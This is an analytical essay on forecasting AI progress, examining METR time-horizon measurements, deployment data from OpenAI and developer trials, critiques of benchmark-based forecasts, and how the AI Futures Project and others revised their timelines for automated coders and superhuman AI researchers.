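METR designed its update of 20 November 2026 partly to address saturation and the lack of tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that were more open-ended. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on the new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled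 people METR had tested.

Models did much worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also had them grade philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. According to Newsroom America, which draws on MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a researcher who picks a new direction may not know for months whether it was a good choice. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

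Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. A verdict such as "none were useful" can't show this improvement, because a model's designs could go from hopeless to nearly good enough without changing the verdict. Forecasters can apply the doubling time of 3.6 months to software work with checkable answers, but they need separate evidence for the rest of a researcher's job.

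### What an hour means on METR's chart

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They wrote the chance of success as

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the human time, and f converts time into difficulty. METR's method makes f a straight line. The two statisticians' first version lets f be any smooth curve that never falls, as long as it is the same for every AI.

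Their second version also lets each task's difficulty vary around that curve, with related tasks sharing part of the variation. It also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, METR's AI models would be expected to pass all or fail all of their attempts at a task about 60% of the time. They actually did so 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than eight separate results.

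Nguyen and Fithian held back about a fifth of the groups of related tasks at a time and predicted the results on them. Both versions of their method beat an improved form of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual AI models the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

In a new analysis of METR's time horizons, half-hour tasks were only slightly harder for AI models than two-minute ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though the two steps look equal on METR's chart. The new method substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new figures fall outside METR's 95% intervals. All the methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models.

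METR's trend seems to track the models' ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability (α) directly and rescaled it to fit METR's chart, it matched METR's time horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996.

Long extrapolations are less safe. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nothing guarantees that f stays straight beyond them. Suppose ability keeps growing at its present rate, which currently doubles the horizon every 3.6 months. The time needed to get from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours then depends on how quickly difficulty rises with length:

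| Difficulty added by each further doubling of task length | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as now | 4.7 months | April 2027 |
| The same as now | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| Twice as much as now | 19 months | mid-2028 |

Cotra's point that agents could divide a large project among themselves suggests that difficulty will rise slowly as projects get longer. But METR's results on judgement suggest that it will rise quickly, if longer projects depend more on choices whose consequences take months to appear.

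The growth of ability is itself uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits four growth curves to METR's data. The curves match the past equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster who extends the trend line by several years is therefore guessing both how fast ability will grow and how it will convert into hours.

Time horizons are an even weaker guide to useful work outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little relation between how long video-understanding tasks take humans and how often AI succeeds at them, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A 27-hour horizon is therefore very weak evidence that AI can do a 27-hour accounting job.

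### Passing a test and doing the job

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most cited coding benchmarks, gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on their fixes. METR (2026) examined whether project maintainers would accept such fixes. The Decoder reports that four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, because the code was poor, broke something else or didn't fix the main problem.

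Maintainers also disagree about code written by people, so METR had them review human fixes as a baseline. The figure of about one half already adjusts for this. According to daily.dev's summary, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. The acceptance rate may also have risen more slowly than test scores, though that finding is weaker.

METR doesn't consider this a basic limit on what the agents can do. The agents got one attempt, whereas a human contributor would revise the code after hearing the maintainer's objections. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The study is good evidence that forecasters should not read a benchmark score of 60% as a 60% chance of usable work, but it doesn't measure the gap between the two for the models of late 2026.

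### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

In 2026 OpenAI published two reports called *Research acceleration*, one in September and one in November, about how its research staff use coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and work through a job in many steps. The November figures cover real requests, sorted by how long a person would probably have needed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents finished with no human help:

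| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to each column gives a rough time horizon for unaided work. At 50% success, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At 80% success, it rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Each curve is fitted to two rounded numbers, and the 80% figures fall far below the shortest band, so they are much less reliable.

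In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded at a task, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If the excluded cases were more often failures, the reported success rates are too high. Nobody timed a person on these tasks or ran a fixed test. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series. The September report also shows that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

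OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Suppose that in both March and October, agents succeed on 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If 72% are routine, it is 46%. The whole improvement between the two months could in principle come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, with no change in the agents.

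The change may equally have hidden some progress. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users outside the company who had requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Sorting tasks by length controls for longer requests, but not for harder requests of the same length. OpenAI could separate model progress from changes in the requests by running every new model on a fixed sample of old requests.

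Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. The other 75% may include tasks that agents finished with some help, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in counting them all as failures.

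The same reports contain usage figures, which forecasters should treat as measures of input. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day on agents in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Some of the increase reflects a move to more expensive models. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents. Researchers clearly value the agents, but none of these figures shows how much faster the research went.

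### METR's developer trials

Experiments can directly measure whether AI speeds up work. In early 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The result surprised many people and is still often quoted, but the tools tested are now nearly two years old.

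A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR thinks the new trial data are only very weak evidence of how much developers gain from AI, because the people and tasks that gain most were missing. The true gain is therefore probably larger than the trial found. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long any one task took.

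As AI tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, so the experiment will understate the benefit even more. A forecaster who compared successive trials could conclude that gains had levelled off when only the sample had changed.

Counting output instead avoids that problem but can overstate how much faster people work. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's *Notes* summarizes Thomas Kwa's argument that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies a speed-up of more than twofold for individual researchers. That speed-up is much smaller than the increase in merged code.

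### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that OpenAI's and Google's in-house data have already refuted the best-known AI forecasts. He compares the forecasts with the companies' figures on how long a task their AI can do with 80% success. One of the forecasts is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent. He gets the others by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR time horizons.

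| Source of the 80% time horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's in-house figure | Multiple of Google's in-house figure |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the models in question | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Leading index score on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a time horizon of 26.7 hours, so the in-house figures must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. A curve through OpenAI's published success rates gives a similar figure of 16 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast implied. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models. His explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

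One of the three objections he takes up is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure to compare with. This objection is strong against the largest ratios. Naam's 26.7 hours is for 80% success, whereas in November METR measured 27 hours for the best public models at 50%. With a curve of the usual steepness, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one, or a little under seven hours. Using METR's measurements, the ratio for OpenAI would be about 34 instead of 133. METR's new tasks are harder, so the comparison is loose, but much of the larger ratio seems to come from the conversion.

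Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain part of the 133 figure, which compares OpenAI's staff with the best model from any company, but not the 33 figure, which uses the scores of the models concerned. Naam says he uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI has, and he calls on it to release comparable data. METR's study of Anthropic can't supply the missing detail because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

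The last objection is that some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. This does the most damage, because of how an 80% threshold works. If agents can complete only a share c of tasks at any length, METR's curve becomes

p = c / (1 + (t / h)^β)

With h at eight hours and β at 1, even a small share of impossible tasks has a large effect on the 80% horizon:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
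|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 6.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 15% | 5.6 hours | 30 minutes |
| 19% | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 hours | None |

If a little over 19% of delegated tasks were impossible, that alone would produce the whole 33-fold gap. These could include tasks that the researcher described badly or dropped, or that the agent had no permission to do. METR's benchmark contains few such cases because its tasks have clear instructions and its human times come only from people who succeeded. OpenAI has not published how often a human colleague would have succeeded with the same requests, and without that number nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to the agents.

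Someone planning to replace staff with agents can't easily dismiss the impossible tasks, because real work is full of them, so Naam's low figures are the relevant ones for that purpose. The 50% horizon is much more robust for judging how capable the models are. It also differs between sources, but only about twelvefold, with 2.2 hours in OpenAI's October data against METR's 27.

### When deployment data override the trend

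Deployment evidence often lags behind benchmarks temporarily, because firms take time to adopt a tool and workers take time to learn it. The 2.2 hours that agents managed in-house in October 2026 is about what METR measured for the best models between April and August 2025. If the gap is only a delay, in-house results should follow METR's trend more than a year later.

If useful work follows an exponential benchmark trend with a fixed delay, the ratio between the two stays constant and their lines run parallel on a logarithmic chart. If the line for in-house work is flatter, the benchmark overstates the growth of useful work as well as its level. METR's doubling time is 3.6 months, and a rough estimate for OpenAI's delegated tasks is five months. If both trends continued, a twelvefold gap would become about 23-fold in a year. But the five-month estimate is based on four percentages, and the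 mix of tasks changed by an unknown amount, so it isn't yet good enough evidence that the lines are diverging.

Deployment data should override the benchmark's estimate of the current level of ability whenever the forecast is about the same kind of work as the deployment data. For example, a forecaster might estimate the length of task that OpenAI's agents will finish unaided half the time in October 2027. Starting from the 2.2 hours in the deployment data, the forecast is about 22 hours at METR's growth rate and 12 at the slower one. Starting from METR's 27 hours, it is about 270. The choice of starting point changes the forecast more than tenfold, enough to determine whether the forecaster hits or misses her range, while the choice of growth rate changes it by less than a factor of two. Election forecasters made the same correction when they stopped reading early polls literally and converted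 them into votes.

Deployment data deserve less weight when they describe old models, or when the people who benefit most have dropped out of the sample. In 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed the developers it studied by 19%. A forecaster who took this as a sign that the time-horizon trend was about to fail would have been wrong, because the trend sped up. A new model's test results arrive within days of its release, but evidence about its use at work takes months. In the meantime, a forecaster can estimate the model's performance at work by applying the last known ratio between test scores and work performance to its new score.

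Forecasters should rely on deployment data instead of the growth rate when the ratio has widened over several generations of models, on comparable tasks, and for a known reason. Such a reason already exists in choosing research directions, where success is slow to confirm and models get little quick feedback to learn from. Models also did badly on METR's judgement tasks. In monitoring training runs, where OpenAI's agents succeed alone in 79% of cases, there is no such reason, and forecasters are better justified in expecting that work to follow the benchmark trend.

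## How AI forecasters have revised their forecasts

Several groups have published AI forecasts and later graded them against results. The early forecasters mostly underestimated AI. Later ones predicted test scores more accurately but still misjudged some of AI's effects.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark of contest problems, commissioned forecasts of the best AI score on each of four tests. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each test. They gave a probability distribution for the best score at the end of June in each of the next four years.

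For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, where the best score when they made the forecast was 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition test and somewhat slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand pictures altered to fool them.

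The MATH miss depended on the release of one model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast for 2026, made with a tool that had no such limit. By mid-2022 the score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

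Trend extrapolation would not have helped forecasters with MATH, because the test was new and had almost no past scores to extend. A reference class of other new tests might have helped. One reader pointed out that on LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction. He chose that example after seeing the MATH result, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen, but it suggests that forecasts for a new test with very low scores need a much wider range than the MATH forecasters gave.

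Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year and published his reasoning. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, and the Hypermind forecasters were again far off on MMLU. For MATH, Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points, mostly from sources on his list, though he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

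### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to try to change each other's minds. Some were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting contests, and others were experts in the subjects. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

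Experts were more accurate about AI than superforecasters. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the AI outcomes that happened, and experts gave 24.6%, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

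Some of the superforecasters' error came from not knowing the latest results. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, because they didn't know Minerva had jumped to 50% that summer. The score passed 55% within a year. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time. A forecaster who started from the current score but knew nothing else about AI would have avoided the worst of this error.

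### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest ran a survey about 2025, the one in which Cotra underestimated AI companies' revenue. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

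| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was more accurate than extrapolating from the latest change. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the score from 2% to 24%, and continued gains at that pace would have brought the score close to the maximum within months.

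Cybench is the strongest example in favor of trusting the trend. Many respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts didn't extrapolate past scores, and argued instead that the test was hard or that companies would not want to publish high hacking scores. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate.

The survey's respondents forecast AI's effects less accurately. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models on cybersecurity, 65% on acting autonomously and 30% on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6%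 did.

Other grades are harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It attached no probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could mean that its writers are poor forecasters or that they choose bold predictions. Cotra graded ten of her forecasts for 2026 five months early. She had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this forecast had clearly failed, but when she checked, the answer was less clear (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

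### AI 2027 and its first model

Few groups have published as many revisions as the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later because they gave some probability to AGI taking decades. Many readers mistook the scenario for a median forecast.

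The dates rested partly on a model by Eli Lifland and others of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In one version, the model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and extended it to the length a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland set at ten years of work. It gave about 40% weight to ordinary exponential growth and about as much to a curve in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. It then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research, and repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

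The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected most strongly to the faster curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, then

time for n doublings = (T / α) × (1 − (1 − α)^n)

The model assumed that the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months (T) and that each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (α = 0.1). The doublings can't take more than 45 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon before the end of 2029 whatever the starting horizon. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter, takes about 52 doublings but only 45 months. Under ordinary exponential growth, starting that much lower would add 13 years.

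He also complained that the model treated α as exactly 10%, though it was one of the model's most important parameters, and that nobody had shown that this curve fitted past data. One argument for the curve was that companies now release AI models sooner after finishing them. He showed that shorter delays would make recent growth look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

The modellers replied that their results did depend on the starting point. In the full simulation, cutting the starting time horizon to nanoseconds moved the median from 2027 to 2035, although the most likely year hardly changed. They added uncertainty about α. They first said the criticism would not move their median much, but later said it plausibly would.

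In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argued that nobody can avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone considering law school, for example, would pay a large cost now for a career that AGI might cut short. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but not to trust a particular curve. Titotal's main complaint was that readers were taking the model more seriously than its evidence justified.

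### The December 2025 revision

The group rebuilt its model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) works in three stages.

The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The forecaster chooses the METR time horizon that such an AI would need and extends the trend to that point. In the model, growth slows as computing power and hiring become harder to increase, and speeds up as AI helps with research.

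The second stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human AI researchers unnecessary. Reaching that point requires research taste, the group's term for skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

In the third stage, AI improves itself. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In 38% of the simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before.

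With Lifland's median values, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, using the faster curve. The new one predicted December 2031. The group gave approximate causes for the five-year difference:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI's help before full automation | 2 years |
| New estimates of the time-horizon trend and other quantities | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
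| Counting the computation that experiments need | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years came from AI's performance in 2025, when time horizons at 80% success grew more slowly than the group expected. Most of the rest came from finding mistakes and omissions in the old model. For example, it ignored that improvements become harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before the arrival of a superhuman coder.

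Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unnoticed flaws in the model. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030, although he intuitively expected it to come sooner.

### Revisions during 2026

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) published *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They had adopted METR's new task set and added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

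He also lowered the time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This shortened his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. Opus 4.6 therefore affected his forecast twice, once through its measured time horizon and once through his estimate of the time horizon required. The second change is legitimate if he learned something about the model that METR's score had missed, but otherwise he counted the same evidence twice.

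By August the AI Futures Project had become unhappy with relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the threshold. One extrapolates AI company revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

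Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was then 2, that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. METR's developer trial had suggested an uplift of as little as 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 takes almost nine doublings and moves the date to the spring of 2030.

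Kokotajlo took some confidence from the three methods giving almost the same date. But their agreement is weaker evidence because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

The same update graded *AI 2027*. Progress had run at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure. At three quarters of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The largest error was in how prominent a public concern AI would be. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reported no sign of this.

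### Keeping only the runs that matched

Estimates METR published in November imply that Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate with AI's help and about 1.2 times that rate without it. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7.

Lifland and colleagues found this very surprising because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimated that it put real progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

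They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff reported | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate | February 2027 |

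The last method left the model unchanged. Each run of the model uses one set of values for the uncertain quantities, drawn from ranges the forecasters had already chosen. They kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman researcher was only three months away.

This is a standard way to update a simulation, and it is correct if one of the model's runs describes the world. It also assumes that the 1.7 is accurate and that AI caused it. Those assumptions matter most when the observation is surprising, because all the remaining runs come from the edge of the distribution. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's August version would have reached 1.7, mostly through very strong feedback from AI to AI research, which would then continue. If Anthropic sped up for a reason that the model leaves out, none of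 the remaining runs will include that reason.

The result is also fragile. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, the forecast moved later, because the surviving runs had typically been accelerating even faster. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong, including bad parameter values and missing mechanisms, but reached no firm conclusions. Their own forecasts were less extreme than the February date.

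### How others read the same report

Cotra estimated how much faster researchers would have to be working if METR was right. She calculated that if training computation is still growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. Epoch AI's growth rates give a factor of about 3.2. She used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

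Better algorithms need both researchers and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and computation stays on trend, making algorithms improve two to three times faster requires labour to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers are also using up the easy improvements faster, so she raised the figure to about ten. That is surprisingly close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff had estimated for themselves. She thought that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year, and that Anthropic had already crossed its own policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

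In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separated two questions that others had merged. Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration requires a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour produces more effective research, and the research produces better AI.

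He thought the evidence for the first link was strong, since two years' worth of normal gains on Anthropic's index had coincided with far more extra labour than he had expected. He thought the evidence for the second link was weak. Progress had doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless, but a shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He revised the third link slightly upward and concluded that it "could still go either way".

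Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training computation but not in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast if AI's help stays the same. If progress became twice as fast, everything else would then account for a factor of about 1.6.

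He also questioned the staff's estimates. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Because extra people get in each other's way, he treated one person working seven times as fast as equivalent to about 49 people. OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of the team's staff to a similar question, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

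The comparison has weaknesses, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing current models with GPT-5.2, an older model, and they work at a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true figure to be higher than 1.3, but his argument still weakens the only public evidence that matched Cotra's calculation.

### Doubting the model or doubting the observation

Tadepalli's explanation is an example of a rival model, one that differs from the AI Futures Project's in its structure. A forecaster who keeps only the matching runs has in effect given every rival a probability of zero. Suppose that before November she had given a rival a 20% chance of being right, and that the rival made a speed-up like the one METR reported 40% likely, against 4% under the original model. If the speed-up is certain,

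probability of the rival = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.08 / 0.112 = 71%

The surprise raises the probability of the rival model to 71%, even though the forecaster had thought it unlikely. The effect on her dates depends on what the rival predicts. Suppose the matching runs of the original model give a 90% chance of a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Under the rival, much of the speed-up came from a one-time increase in experiments, and the chance is 25%. Her forecast should be 0.29 × 90% + 0.71 × 25%, or about 44%, which is about half the forecast from the matching runs alone.

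She may also doubt that the speed-up happened as METR described, since the estimate depends on assumptions about test difficulty and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain observations, which is to work out the answer for each possibility and average them. If there was no such speed-up, the rival loses ground, because it had made one more likely:

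probability of the rival without the speed-up = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.96) = 13.5%

If she is 70% sure of the speed-up, the rival's probability is 0.7 × 71% + 0.3 × 13.5%, or about 54%.

Under the two models together, the speed-up had only an 11% chance before METR's report. Raising that to 70% requires the report to be about 18 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. Someone who thinks METR could easily have produced the same report by mistake should be well below 70% and keep more confidence in the original model.

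### Testing for overreaction

The published medians moved a long way in both directions:

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 2031 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
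| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Other forecasters also changed direction. Wiblin (2026) describes how AGI timelines shortened in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and by the second half of the year were longer than before those models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a later version of the piece, adds that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting rapid self-improvement.

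The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for such swings in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates correctly, the two are linked:

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

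A forecaster who goes from 50% to certainty in one step has a movement of 0.25 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.25. One who goes from 50% to 80% and back to 50% has a movement of 0.18 and no fall in uncertainty. If she does this often, she is overreacting. Movement smaller than the fall in uncertainty suggests underreaction.

To apply the test to the AI Futures Project, we need probabilities for one fixed event. These numbers are invented but follow the direction of the group's revisions. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 went from 20% in April 2025 to 8% in December, 15% in April 2026, 25% in August and 60% in November. The movement is 0.15, while uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. Total movement will reach 0.31 if the researcher arrives by the deadline and 0.51 if it doesn't. Either total is well above the 0.16 that a correct forecaster would average.

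One such sequence is weak evidence. Movement can't be negative, so up to about half of correct forecasters could reach twice the average by chance, and up to 31% could reach 0.51. Most of the movement also came from one step in November. The test needs many forecasts on many questions, and the group has only a few.

Changes to the milestones also make the revisions harder to interpret. A superhuman coder is somewhat more demanding than an automated coder, and a superhuman researcher is a different milestone. The forecasts' assumptions changed too. Until August, some of the group had assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI down, although the group's documents implied that the forecasts allowed for a slowdown. From then on, all the forecasts were for progress as fast as is technically possible. A new definition changes the forecast without any change of belief, and if someone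 does slow AI down, nobody will be able to grade the forecast.

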